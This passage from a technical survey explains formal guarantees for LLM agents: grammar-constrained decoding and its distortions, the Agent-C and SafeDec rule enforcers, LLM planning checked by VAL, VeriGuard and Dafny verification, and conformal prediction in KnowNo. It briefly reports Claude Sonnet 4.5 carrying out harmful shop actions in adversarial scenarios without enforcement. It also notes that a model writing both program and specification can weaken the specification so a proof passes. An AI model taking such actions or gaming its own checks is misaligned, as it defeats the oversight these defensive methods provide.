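Both words can begin a permitted command, so the mask leaves their probabilities unchanged. The model usually starts with "drive", after which the mask allows only "home", so the taxi usually drives home. The last column is calculated from the model's probabilities for the full commands, which are 0.9·0.01 = 0.009 for "drive home" and 0.1·0.9 = 0.09 for "refuel now". Without the mask, the model would write "refuel now" ten times as often as "drive home", and most of its other answers would also send the taxi to the station.

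Every output is still in L, but the masked policy differs from the original one, so a regret bound that relies on the model's exact probabilities, such as the one for decision-pretrained transformers, may not apply to it. This problem does not arise if each action is a single token and the software stops reading after it, because there is no continuation to consider.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the distortion with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. When they asked the model for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90 percent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that permits 00000 and every five-digit string starting with 1, and the rate fell to 30 percent. The model wrote 0 as its first digit about half the time, and the mask then allowed only 00000.

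To sample from the model's own distribution over valid texts, the software has to choose token y with a probability proportional to

p(y | x)·c(xy),

where c(xy) is the probability that the model, writing freely after xy, would produce a text in L. Masking replaces every c above zero with 1. Computing c exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually infeasible.

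### What the corrections cost

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards invalid outputs. It samples from exactly the right distribution. In the taxi example, 9.9 percent of the model's outputs are valid, so it needs about ten attempts on average. If only one output in a million were valid, it would need about a million.

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* proposes a method called ASAp, which begins as ordinary masking and learns from each output. After the first "drive home", the software has recorded that only 1 percent of the probability after "drive" leads to a permitted command, so it lowers its estimate of c from 1 to 0.01. On the next attempt, it chooses "drive" with a probability of 0.009/(0.009 + 0.1), or 8 percent. Once "refuel now" has also appeared, the probability reaches the correct 9 percent. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* proves that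 the estimates never fall below the true c and converge to it as the number of outputs grows without limit, provided that the unconstrained model always stops eventually. The values of c depend on the prompt, so an agent that gets a new prompt at every step would have to relearn them each time.

With a realistic number of outputs, ASAp can be worse than no correction. Özgü, Wu and colleagues, in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), ran ASAp with Mistral-7B for 100 outputs on each of 14 grammars and measured how far each method's distribution was from the correct one. ASAp's distribution was further away than plain masking's on 11 of the grammars, and ASAp took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking.

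The paper's own method, SHIM, estimates c with a small statistical model trained in advance on 1,000 outputs per grammar. This model takes as input the parser's current state, the progress within the current word and the candidate token. A version using logistic regression came closer to the correct distribution than masking did on 12 of the 14 grammars, and took 2.5 seconds per output. It also beat masking on three of four database queries. The correction would be exact if the estimates equaled c, but no theorem limits their error. SHIM keeps the mask, so its outputs are still always grammatical.

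The distortion is small if the model would rarely write anything forbidden without masking. If the prompt listed the permitted commands and the two continuation probabilities in the table rose to 0.95 and 0.99, the correct probability of "drive" would be 89.6 percent, almost the same as with masking.

### Constraints and reasoning

If a grammar permits only a few commands, the model cannot write out its reasoning. Developers can avoid this by letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the final command. The guarantee then covers only the command, but that is the only part the taxi carries out.

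Another approach is to train the model under the constraint. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask in place, which still provides the grammatical guarantee, and uses reinforcement learning to reward the complete output, with a penalty for departing from the original model. A model trained this way could learn that starting with "drive" leads to a bad command. However, the training teaches the model to earn rewards, not to restore its original distribution.

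### Agent-C: rules about tool calls

Grammars can also be combined with rules about the order of actions. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe a shop assistant that must identify a customer before it opens an order. In their system, Agent-C, the formal rule requires that an earlier search by email found a user, and that this user owns the order. With a model whose weights are public, Agent-C handles each tool call as follows:

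1. The model writes a tool name and arguments under a grammar for tool calls.
2. The software looks up facts that the rules mention, such as who owns the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into a logical formula.
4. A solver called Z3 determines whether the record can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rules. If it can, the call goes ahead.
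5. Otherwise the software deletes the call and the model writes another one.

Commercial providers do not reveal the probabilities of all tokens, so with GPT-5 or Claude, Agent-C lets the model finish its call, checks the call and prompts the model again if necessary. Only the version for open models relies on token-level control, although Xiao and colleagues describe Agent-C in general as doing so.

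Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record complies with the rules and Agent-C returns a tool call, the extended record complies too. The software also rejects a call if the solver cannot decide within its time limit whether the call complies, so a timeout cannot allow a violation. The proof assumes that nothing else changes the tools' data in the meantime.

"Complies" here means that some continuation would satisfy the rules, so Agent-C, like a monitor, cannot make the agent meet an outstanding requirement such as closing a file. If the agent tries to end the session with the file still open, Agent-C ends the session with an error status, and the theorem about complete sessions does not cover that session.

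The tests used τ-Bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. With Agent-C, Qwen3-32B completed 53 percent of the retail tasks within the rules, compared with 37 percent with AgentSpec and 26 percent without enforcement. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, with 39 percent compared with 36. Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 retail scenarios in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful actions in five of them without enforcement and in none with Agent-C.

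Agents with Agent-C obeyed the formal rules in every run, as the theorem predicts. This does not show that those rules capture the shop's policy. The policy requires the customer's explicit approval before certain changes, and Kamath and colleagues added a tool that the agent calls to record this approval. An agent that called the tool without asking the customer would satisfy the formal rule but break the policy.

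Enforcement increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds. Deleting and rewriting a call took fewer tokens than prompting again. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote 359 tokens per step with the first method and 600 with the second. It completed 42 percent of tasks with the first method and 37 percent with the second.

### SafeDec: rules about a robot's path

*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) applies masks to transformers that steer robots through buildings. These models receive camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug", and choose among a few movements. The rules are written in signal temporal logic (STL), which resembles LTL but can refer to measured quantities and time intervals. The rule G ¬R, for example, requires the robot to always stay out of region R.

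The word "forward" does not reveal whether the robot will enter R. SafeDec therefore predicts the result of each possible action,

x′ = f(x, a),

where x is the robot's position and direction and f is a simplified model of its motion. The hard version masks every action whose predicted path violates the rule. The soft version uses robustness, a number that STL assigns to each path, such as the distance to the nearest forbidden region. It raises the scores of actions with high robustness but rules nothing out, so it has no guarantee.

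The table shows results for the rule about forbidden regions, with three robot models in simulated homes. Each entry covers 200 episodes and gives the share that obeyed the rule, then the share in which the robot completed its task. The filter replaces a forbidden action with a default such as turning on the spot.

| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72% / 82.5% | 75.5% / 82% | 77% / 82.5% |
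| Filter | 100% / 72% | 100% / 78.5% | 100% / 75.5% |
| Hard mask | 100% / 72.5% | 100% / 81% | 100% / 78.5% |
| Soft version | 93% / 76% | 83% / 82.5% | 87.5% / 83.5% |

The hard mask's success rate was 0.5 to 5 percentage points higher than the filter's for every combination of three robot models and four rules. This is probably because the mask lets the robot model choose among the remaining actions, whereas the filter imposes a default action.

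*Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) proposes changing the model's action probabilities only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of STL satisfaction.

### From a constraint on text to a constraint on outcomes

To enforce a rule about outcomes, the decoder needs to know the current state and what each action will do. Agent-C reads the state from databases and needs no model of the environment, because its rules concern the calls themselves. SafeDec needs both an accurate position and a motion model, and Kapoor and colleagues claim provable satisfaction only "under assumed dynamics".

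They tested this assumption by adding random errors of about 1 centimeter and 1 degree to each step, and reported a relatively small drop in rule satisfaction. A safety margin around forbidden regions helps, but it can't guarantee that the robot stays out of them if errors have no upper limit. If the error toward a region is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, and the robot keeps 3 centimeters away, each step has a 0.13 percent chance of taking it into the region. Over 200 steps at that distance, the chance of entering at least once is about 24 percent.

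The formula also has to describe the harm it is meant to prevent. In another benchmark, which counts dangerous contact with objects, the hard mask reduced Flare's average safety cost from 0.192 to 0.115. The remaining cost shows that the formulas, the position data or the motion model missed some of this contact.

Even with perfect predictions, a mask that checks only the next step can allow an action after which no safe action remains, just as a monitor can. Engineers can avoid this by defining the language L for the next answer as the set of actions that a shield permits in the current state. Every completed answer is then an action the shield permits, so the shield's proof applies as long as its assumptions hold.

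### Dead ends

A dead end is a text after which no token is permitted. An exact mask never leads to one, because it permits a token only if the resulting text can be completed to a text in L. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) analyzes the distortion in systems where a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check. It assumes that at least one permitted token always has positive probability.

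Dead ends occur when the mask checks less than the full rule. For example, a grammar for program code can permit a call to a function that does not exist. The software detects the error later and has to go back. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes masking and ASAp as versions of one algorithm that differ in how far they go back. Masking returns to the token just before the error, which is fast but distorts the distribution most, while ASAp returns to the beginning. The paper's own method picks the return point at random, usually a recent token that the model was uncertain about, which trades some accuracy for speed.

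A text can also be close to a dead end without any visible error. In the table above, the only permitted word after "drive" had a probability of 0.01, which the mask raised to 1. The software already computes the total Z, so it can treat a very small value as a warning that the model was about to write something else.

A token limit creates dead ends too, because a valid beginning may leave too few tokens to finish. But the limit also makes completion a safety property, and for a finite automaton the mask can enforce it with the same kind of invariant that keeps the taxi's tank from running empty. Let d be the smallest number of tokens, including the end token, that would complete a permitted text. The software permits a token only if, after adding it, d is at most the number of tokens left. If the shortest text in L fits within the limit, some token is always permitted, and the model always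 finishes with a text in L.

Sometimes the model can continue the text, but no useful action complies with the rules, for instance because the customer cannot be identified. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C issues a call that changes nothing and records the error, so the model can try something else at the next step. Developers can also always allow an action such as "stop", provided that stopping is safe, which may not be true for a taxi on a highway.

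## Soundness and completeness: checking plans and programs before use

Masks and shields restrict an agent one action at a time. If the agent first writes out its whole plan, software can check the plan and reject it before the agent acts. Software can also check a program that will later choose the actions.

### A planning problem in PDDL

Automated planning searches for a sequence of actions that leads from an initial state to a goal. In classical planning, the planner knows the full state and every action has a single, certain outcome. Researchers usually write these problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the available actions, each with a precondition and an effect, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. For a taxi, the domain file might define driving like this:

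```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (taxi-at ?from) (road ?from ?to) (>= (fuel) 1))
  :effect (and (not (taxi-at ?from)) (taxi-at ?to) (decrease (fuel) 1)))
```

The precondition is that the taxi is at the starting place, a road leads to the destination, and the taxi has at least one unit of fuel. The effect is that the taxi moves to the destination and uses one unit. Similar definitions cover picking up a passenger, dropping one off, and refueling at the pump, which fills the tank to four units.

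Suppose the taxi is at the harbor with one unit of fuel, and a passenger at the market wants to go to the hotel. Roads connect the harbor, the pump and the market to each other, and the market to the hotel. The shortest plan that works has six actions: drive to the pump, refuel, drive to the market, pick up, drive to the hotel, drop off. The taxi has to refuel first because driving straight to the market would empty its tank.

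A plan is valid if each action's precondition holds when it is executed and the final state satisfies the goal. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it returns a plan whenever a valid one exists. Here, a planner is optimal if the plan it returns has the fewest actions of any valid plan.

VAL, a standard tool, checks a plan's validity by going through it once. Optimality is much harder to check because it requires ruling out every shorter plan. Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) note in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* that finding a plan can also be very hard, since some versions of PDDL planning need exponential memory in the worst case and others are undecidable. Proofs of completeness therefore usually assume a finite number of states.

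### Generating plans and checking them

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposed a loop in which a language model suggests a plan and external critics check it. If a critic finds an error, the software describes it in the next prompt and the model tries again. Hard critics such as VAL check correctness, while soft critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style. The loop returns a plan only when all the hard critics accept it.

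If the hard critics are sound, the whole loop is sound, even if the plans come from a random generator. Completeness depends on the generator. If each attempt independently produces a valid plan with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, this is 97 percent after ten attempts. With p = 0.001, it is 1 percent, and with p = 0 it stays at zero however many attempts the model makes. At temperature zero, the model usually repeats its answer to the same prompt, so further attempts help only if the prompt changes.

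An average success rate is weak evidence of p on a particular problem. In an early test by Kambhampati and colleagues, GPT-4 solved 34 percent of problems in Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks. If p were 0.34 on every problem, 15 independent attempts would solve 99.8 percent of them. With feedback from VAL, the loop solved 82 percent within 15 rounds. If p were 0.42 on 82 percent of the problems and zero on the rest, we would expect both the 34 percent and the 82 percent. This is only an illustration, since the feedback made the real attempts dependent on each other. When the experimenters disguised the names of actions and objects, the loop solved only about 10 percent, but every plan it returned was still valid.

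*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a loop may never end. Limiting the number of rounds solves this, but reaching the limit does not show whether the problem is unsolvable or merely hard for the model. An operator who needs completeness can then run a classical planner. With enough time and memory, the combination finds a plan for every solvable problem with finitely many states, and this guarantee comes entirely from the classical planner.

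The checker could also contain errors. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) describes a plan validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich verified in Isabelle/HOL, a proof system similar to Lean. The validator covers part of PDDL.

### Current benchmark results

Language models now generate valid plans far more often than when Kambhampati and colleagues argued that they cannot plan. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems from eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. A second version of the problems replaced all names with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

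| Planner | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem, but often needed only seconds on a single processor core. The language models required far more computation.

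GPT-5 found one valid plan with 1,729 steps. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of error, a plan of that length would be valid about once in 35 million attempts, so GPT-5's error rate per step on this problem was probably far lower.

The results also show that the models are not complete. All three classical planners solved all 45 problems about passengers in elevators, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 36, so it failed to find a plan for nine solvable problems. In a domain about making sandwiches, Gemini solved 44 problems and the best classical planner solved 31. A classical planner's completeness proof assumes unlimited time and memory, so it does not guarantee a plan within 30 minutes.

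The older benchmark PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 percent of PlanBench problems on average. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but reached 100 percent on three of four problem sets when agents helped it formulate the problems in PDDL. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that Claude 3 Opus did best on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems, solving 59 percent, and that no model exceeded 5 percent when the names were deceptive. These problems have at most five blocks, while those in the newer test have up to 477.

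These benchmarks accept any valid plan. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, and that they know of no purely generative method that guarantees optimality.

### A model's critique of its own plan

A language model can also act as the critic and check its own plans, but this does not make the loop sound. A sound critic never accepts an invalid plan. Suppose a proposed plan is valid with probability p, and the critic accepts valid plans with probability a and invalid ones with probability b. An accepted plan is then valid with probability

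p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

With p = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, 79 percent of accepted plans are valid. On a harder problem with p = 0.01, this falls to 8 percent because most of the plans that reach the critic are invalid. Repeating the loop until the critic accepts a plan does not change these percentages. Even with a much better critic, with b = 0.001, about one in ten accepted plans would be invalid when p = 0.01. VAL has b = 0, so every plan it accepts is valid, however small p is.

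The formula also assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to the planner's. If the same model does both jobs and gets a rule wrong, it may write a plan that breaks the rule and then approve it.

Kambhampati and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-4 had to color graphs so that no two connected points had the same color. Having GPT-4 critique its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colorings and then produced wrong ones. Current models are probably much better critics. Their error rates, if measured on suitable cases, can support a statistical guarantee, but they do not prove that a particular plan is valid.

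### Generated successor functions and goal tests

Katz and colleagues proposed using a language model before the search starts instead of during it. The model writes two Python functions: a successor function, which returns the possible actions in a state and the states they lead to, and a goal test. An ordinary search algorithm then does the planning.

Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search* (2026), define exactly what these functions must do. If f(s, a) is the true result of action a in state s, and a ranges over the actions possible in s, then succ is

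- sound if succ(s) ⊆ {(a, f(s, a))} for every s, so that it never invents a step, and
- complete if succ(s) ⊇ {(a, f(s, a))} for every s, so that it never omits one.

A goal test is sound if it rejects every state that is not a goal, and complete if it accepts every state that is. If the successor function and the goal test are both sound, every plan the search returns is valid. If they are also complete, an exhaustive search finds a plan whenever one exists.

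If the generated code for driving the taxi doesn't check the fuel, breadth-first search returns the four-action plan that leaves the taxi stranded at the market, because it tries shorter plans before longer ones. The search works correctly, but on a different problem, in which taxis can drive with an empty tank. Such errors are likely to affect the result because an illegal shortcut often makes a plan shorter.

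Cao and colleagues found errors of this kind. In Blocksworld, several models wrote code that could pick up a block while the robot arm was already holding one, which made the first block vanish from the state. In the puzzle game Sokoban, code by Llama 3.1 70B allowed the player to push stones onto squares that already held one. This code passed all the unit tests in use at the time but solved none of the problems correctly. Cao and colleagues automatically send failed tests back to the model, and most of the models they tested eventually reached 100 percent accuracy in at least one trial per domain. They state that passing every test does not guarantee soundness or completeness.

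Katz and colleagues instead had a person review the code. They tested their method on the 24 Game, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to get 24. The search solved 1,361 of 1,362 puzzles with each of five versions of GPT-4's code and reported the remaining one as unsolvable. Searching all 1,362 puzzles took less than seven seconds in total. An earlier method that called the model during the search made about 100 calls per puzzle and solved 75 percent of a sample.

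A reviewer can miss an error even in short code. The goal test in Katz and colleagues' paper checks whether the last number equals exactly 24. The only solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8 is 8/(3 − 8/3), which ordinary floating-point arithmetic evaluates as 23.99999999999999. The test rejects this result, so the search would wrongly report the puzzle as unsolvable. This error affects completeness, not soundness, so every solution the search does return could still be correct.

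### Generated heuristics

A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp had language models write heuristics as Python code, while the planner took the actions and their effects from the PDDL files. The heuristic affects only the order in which the search examines states, so every plan the search returns is valid, even if the heuristic is badly wrong.

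The search also remains complete if the number of states is finite and every estimate is a finite number. It never examines a state twice, so it eventually examines every reachable state. An estimate of infinity breaks the guarantee, because planners discard such states as dead ends. Chen and colleagues therefore replace infinity with a large number in their planner, LMPLAN. The heuristic program must also return an answer each time, since a crash or an endless loop can stop the search.

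To also guarantee that a plan is optimal, planners usually use A\*, which continues from the state with the lowest g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. The guarantee holds if the heuristic is admissible, meaning that h never overestimates. Suppose A\* were about to return a plan of cost C although a plan of lower cost C\* exists. Some state on the lower-cost plan would still be waiting, with g + h ≤ C\* < C, so A\* would have continued from that state first. This argument fails if h can be too high.

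In the taxi problem, suppose h is correct everywhere except at the market with three units of fuel, where it is 10 instead of 3. After refueling, driving directly to the market leads to this state, for a total of 3 + 10 = 13. A detour through the harbor reaches the market with two units of fuel, for a total of 4 + 3 = 7. A\* therefore returns the seven-action plan with the detour, which is valid but one action longer than necessary.

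The table shows which guarantees survive an error in generated code, for an exhaustive search of a finite problem.

| Error | All returned plans valid? | Finds a plan whenever one exists? |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic gives wrong finite values | Yes | Yes |
| Heuristic gives infinity for a solvable state | Yes | No |
| Successor function omits a legal step | Yes | No |
| Successor function allows an illegal step | No | No |
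| Goal test rejects a goal state | Yes | No |
| Goal test accepts a non-goal state | No | No |

Corrêa and colleagues generated 25 heuristics per domain and kept the one that did best on training problems. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 of 720 test problems, compared with 243 for a widely used standard heuristic in the same planner and 120 for unguided search. A much faster planner solved 324 with the best traditional heuristic. At least two of DeepSeek-R1's heuristics can overestimate the distance to the goal, so A\* would not be guaranteed to find the shortest plans if it used them.

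### Policies as programs

LMPLAN can also use a language model to write a program that chooses an action in every state, for all problems in a domain. If the program chooses an action whose precondition does not hold, LMPLAN substitutes a random applicable one, and it returns a plan only after reaching the goal. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is sound for any program. It is not complete, because a program might drive the taxi back and forth between the pump and the market forever. LMPLAN can restore completeness by running an exhaustive search alongside the program.

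Program verification can prove properties of the generated program itself. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier checks code against a specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a short example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n. Its postcondition, the statement that must hold at the end, is s = n(n + 1)/2. The proof uses an invariant of the loop: after i steps, s = i(i + 1)/2. This holds at the start, where both sides are zero. Each step adds i + 1, and

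i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2,

so the invariant still holds. When the loop ends, i equals n, which gives the postcondition. Dafny checks all three parts of this argument automatically once someone has supplied the invariant.

*AxDafny* (2026) distinguishes writing a program from writing the invariants and other annotations needed to prove it correct. Language models can do both. In *SEVerA* (2026), a model writes whole agents as Dafny functions, and every answer an agent can return must satisfy a given postcondition. If the verifier is sound, an incorrect invariant cannot make a false postcondition pass, so letting a model write the invariants requires no more trust in it than the generate-and-check loop does.

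### VeriGuard

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, apply program verification to the rules that an agent must follow. From a request in ordinary language, a language model writes a Python function that permits or denies actions, along with a formal contract for this function. A verifier called Nagini then tries to prove the Hoare triple

{precondition} program {postcondition},

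which means that if the precondition holds when the program starts, the program ends with the postcondition true. If the proof fails, the model revises its work. At runtime, the verified function checks each action before the agent carries it out.

Suppose the function for the taxi receives f, the fuel left after a proposed move, and d, the number of further moves to the pump. The postcondition might be "if the function permits the move, then f > d". A proof covers all values of f and d, but not how the function gets them. In VeriGuard, another language model extracts these values from the agent's data. If it extracts 14 units of fuel instead of 4, the verified function may permit a move that strands the taxi.

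On a benchmark of attacks against agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard lowered the average attack success rate from 52 percent to zero. A language model that judged the actions directly also achieved zero, so this result is not evidence that formal proof helps. However, agents completed 63 percent of tasks with VeriGuard, compared with 40 percent with the language model judge. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification. On a test of rules for web agents, VeriGuard with GPT-4o caught 99 percent of forbidden actions. The proofs could be correct even for the 1 percent it missed, because the contract or the function's inputs may have been wrong.

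### Cheaper proofs and the right theorem

By late 2026, language models were producing research-level mathematical proofs that Lean accepts. A proof checker works whether or not the proof's author is trustworthy, so this ability could make verified software much cheaper. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which Claude Code proposes invariants, constructs proofs and responds to the verifier's error messages. However, a complete program can still fail to verify even when each part of its proof succeeds separately.

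Proofs that are easy to produce do not help much if they prove the wrong theorem. Many experts have usually examined a famous conjecture long before anyone proves it, but the specification for a company's refund agent is new, and perhaps only one person has read it. The taxi's postcondition, for example, holds even for a function that denies every move, so the specification must also require the function to permit every move with f > d. Dantas and colleagues identify specification as the bottleneck in making agents safe, and translating ordinary language into PDDL can also introduce errors.

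The risk is greater when one language model writes both the program and the specification, because the model can make a proof succeed by weakening the specification. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGuard's soundness depends on a user checking the generated contract by hand. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) also runs programs on ordinary test cases after Dafny has verified them. A failed test can expose a specification that the program satisfies but that does not match what users wanted.

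## Coverage: guarantees with a stated error rate

A plan checker can verify that a taxi's plan ends at the Grand Hotel, but not that the passenger who asked for "the Grand" meant the hotel rather than the theater. No formal rule settles such questions, but conformal prediction can use past cases with known answers to limit how often the system is wrong. It replaces the model's single answer with a set of answers. The set's coverage, which is the probability that it contains the correct answer, is at least a number chosen in advance.

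### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains step by step. The method needs a trained model and n calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. Let p(y | x) be the probability the model gives to answer y for input x, and let α be the error rate the user will accept.

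1. For each calibration case, the software computes the score 1 − p(correct answer | x). The score is high if the model considered the correct answer unlikely.
2. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the quantile q.
3. For a new input, the prediction set contains every answer y with p(y | x) ≥ 1 − q.

The coverage then satisfies

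1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit requires that no two scores are equal.

Suppose a taxi company has 19 past rides and accepts an error rate of 10 percent. Since 20·0.9 = 18, q is the 18th-lowest of the 19 scores, or the second-highest. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every destination with a probability of at least 0.15.

| New request | Hotel | Theater | Market | Prediction set |
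|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Grand" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | hotel, theater |
| "The Grand, I'm checking in" | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 | hotel |

With the new ride there are 20 scores, and the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 20 positions when they are ranked. The set contains the correct destination exactly when the new score is among the 18 lowest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90 percent. This proof does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model produces larger sets with the same coverage.

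The calibration set can be too small for the chosen error rate. With eight rides, the threshold would be the ninth score, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set has to contain every destination. An error rate of 1 percent requires at least 99 calibration cases.

The 90 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected. With 19 rides, the coverage of any one calibration set follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution and is below 80 percent about one time in twelve. With 1,000 calibration cases, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage is typically between 88 and 92 percent.

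### Exchangeability and average coverage

The new score is equally likely to take any rank only if the cases are exchangeable. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) defines exchangeable cases as those whose joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent cases from one distribution meet this definition, but a new ride in the tourist season is not exchangeable with rides from the winter.

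Even with exchangeable cases, coverage is an average over situations. Suppose nine passengers in ten are locals, whose destination is always in the set, and one in ten is a visitor, whose destination never is. Coverage is 90 percent, but every visitor ends up in the wrong place. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) describes how averages over prompts can hide the same pattern in language models, with too much coverage on easy prompts and too little on hard ones. Without strong assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for every input from finite data. The company can guarantee coverage for each of a few known groups if it calibrates each group separately. At a 10 percent error rate, each group then needs at least nine calibration cases, but 19 rides would include only about two visitors.

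The average also includes the rides on which the taxi asks the passenger. Suppose that on 60 of 100 rides the set contains several destinations, always including the right one, so the taxi asks. On the other 40 the set contains a single destination, so the taxi drives off without asking, and on 10 of these the destination is wrong. Coverage is 90 percent, but the taxi is wrong on a quarter of the rides on which it doesn't ask.

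### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction sets to decide when a robot should act. In one example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The paper's system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next actions, labeled A to D, and adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question over these options, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as p(y | x). If the prediction set contains one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose from the set, and it stops if the correct action is not there.

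The robot can choose a wrong action only if the correct one is missing from the set, so the coverage guarantee is also a guarantee about task success. Ren and colleagues require it to hold with 99 percent confidence for their particular calibration set of 400 cases. By the Beta formula, they must then calibrate for about 89 percent coverage to meet a target of 85 percent.

The proof assumes that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action, and that the person helps faithfully. In a kitchen test with a target of 85 percent, the plan was right in 87 percent of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76 percent. The guarantee does not cover this gap because it applies to the choice of action, not its execution.

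Ren and colleagues also replaced their model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which favored some answer letters over others regardless of the question. Plan success stayed at 87 percent, as the theorem predicts, but the share of trials in which the robot needed help rose from 67 to 86 percent.

### Errors over many steps

A guarantee for each step is much weaker than a guarantee for the whole task. If each of K sets misses the correct action with probability at most α, the probability of at least one miss can be as high as Kα. If the misses are independent and each has probability α, it is

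1 − (1 − α)^K.

| Steps | Error rate of 1% per step | Error rate of 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 18% | 2.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) proves that the second formula is also an upper bound without independence, as long as each step's error rate is at most α given that all earlier steps were right. Without that condition, only the bound Kα is guaranteed to hold, and for 100 steps at 1 percent it is an uninformative 100 percent. The true error rate can be much lower, and would be 1 percent if all the misses happened on the same runs. Li tested a two-step system that classifies network traffic and then identifies the type of attack. On one of two datasets, cases that were hard at the first step tended to be hard at the second too, which made the overall error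 rate lower than the sum of the two steps' error rates.

The table counts every miss, including those an agent could notice and undo. When an action is irreversible, such as a payment, one miss may be enough to fail the task. An early error can also put the agent in unfamiliar states where further errors are more likely, as happens in imitation learning.

The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error among the steps. For a total error rate of 10 percent over 100 steps, each step gets 0.1 percent, which requires at least 999 calibration cases and usually produces large sets. The robot would then ask for help on most steps.

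### Calibrating on whole runs

Ren and colleagues avoid this division by treating an entire run as one calibration case. Its score is that of its worst step,

1 − minₜ p(correct action at step t | situation at step t),

and the same quantile q then applies at every step of a new run. If the new run's score is at most q, every one of its sets contains the correct action. The guarantee covers the run as a whole, and an error rate of 10 percent needs at least nine calibration runs, although someone has to label every step in them.

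The robot's actions determine which situations it meets later, so a mistake could lead it to situations unlike those in the calibration runs, which all follow correct actions. As long as the set contains the correct action, either the robot takes it or the person selects it, so the next situation also follows correct actions. This can change only after a set omits the correct action, and the guarantee already counts that run as a failure. If several actions are acceptable, the person must choose the acceptable one that the model rates highest, so KnowNo lists the options in order of the model's rating.

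In the main test, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, and the model was told only some of those preferences. The target success rate was 75 percent. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a threshold. Ren and colleagues tuned this threshold to give the same planning error as KnowNo in simulation.

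| Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Steps with help | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% | 0% |

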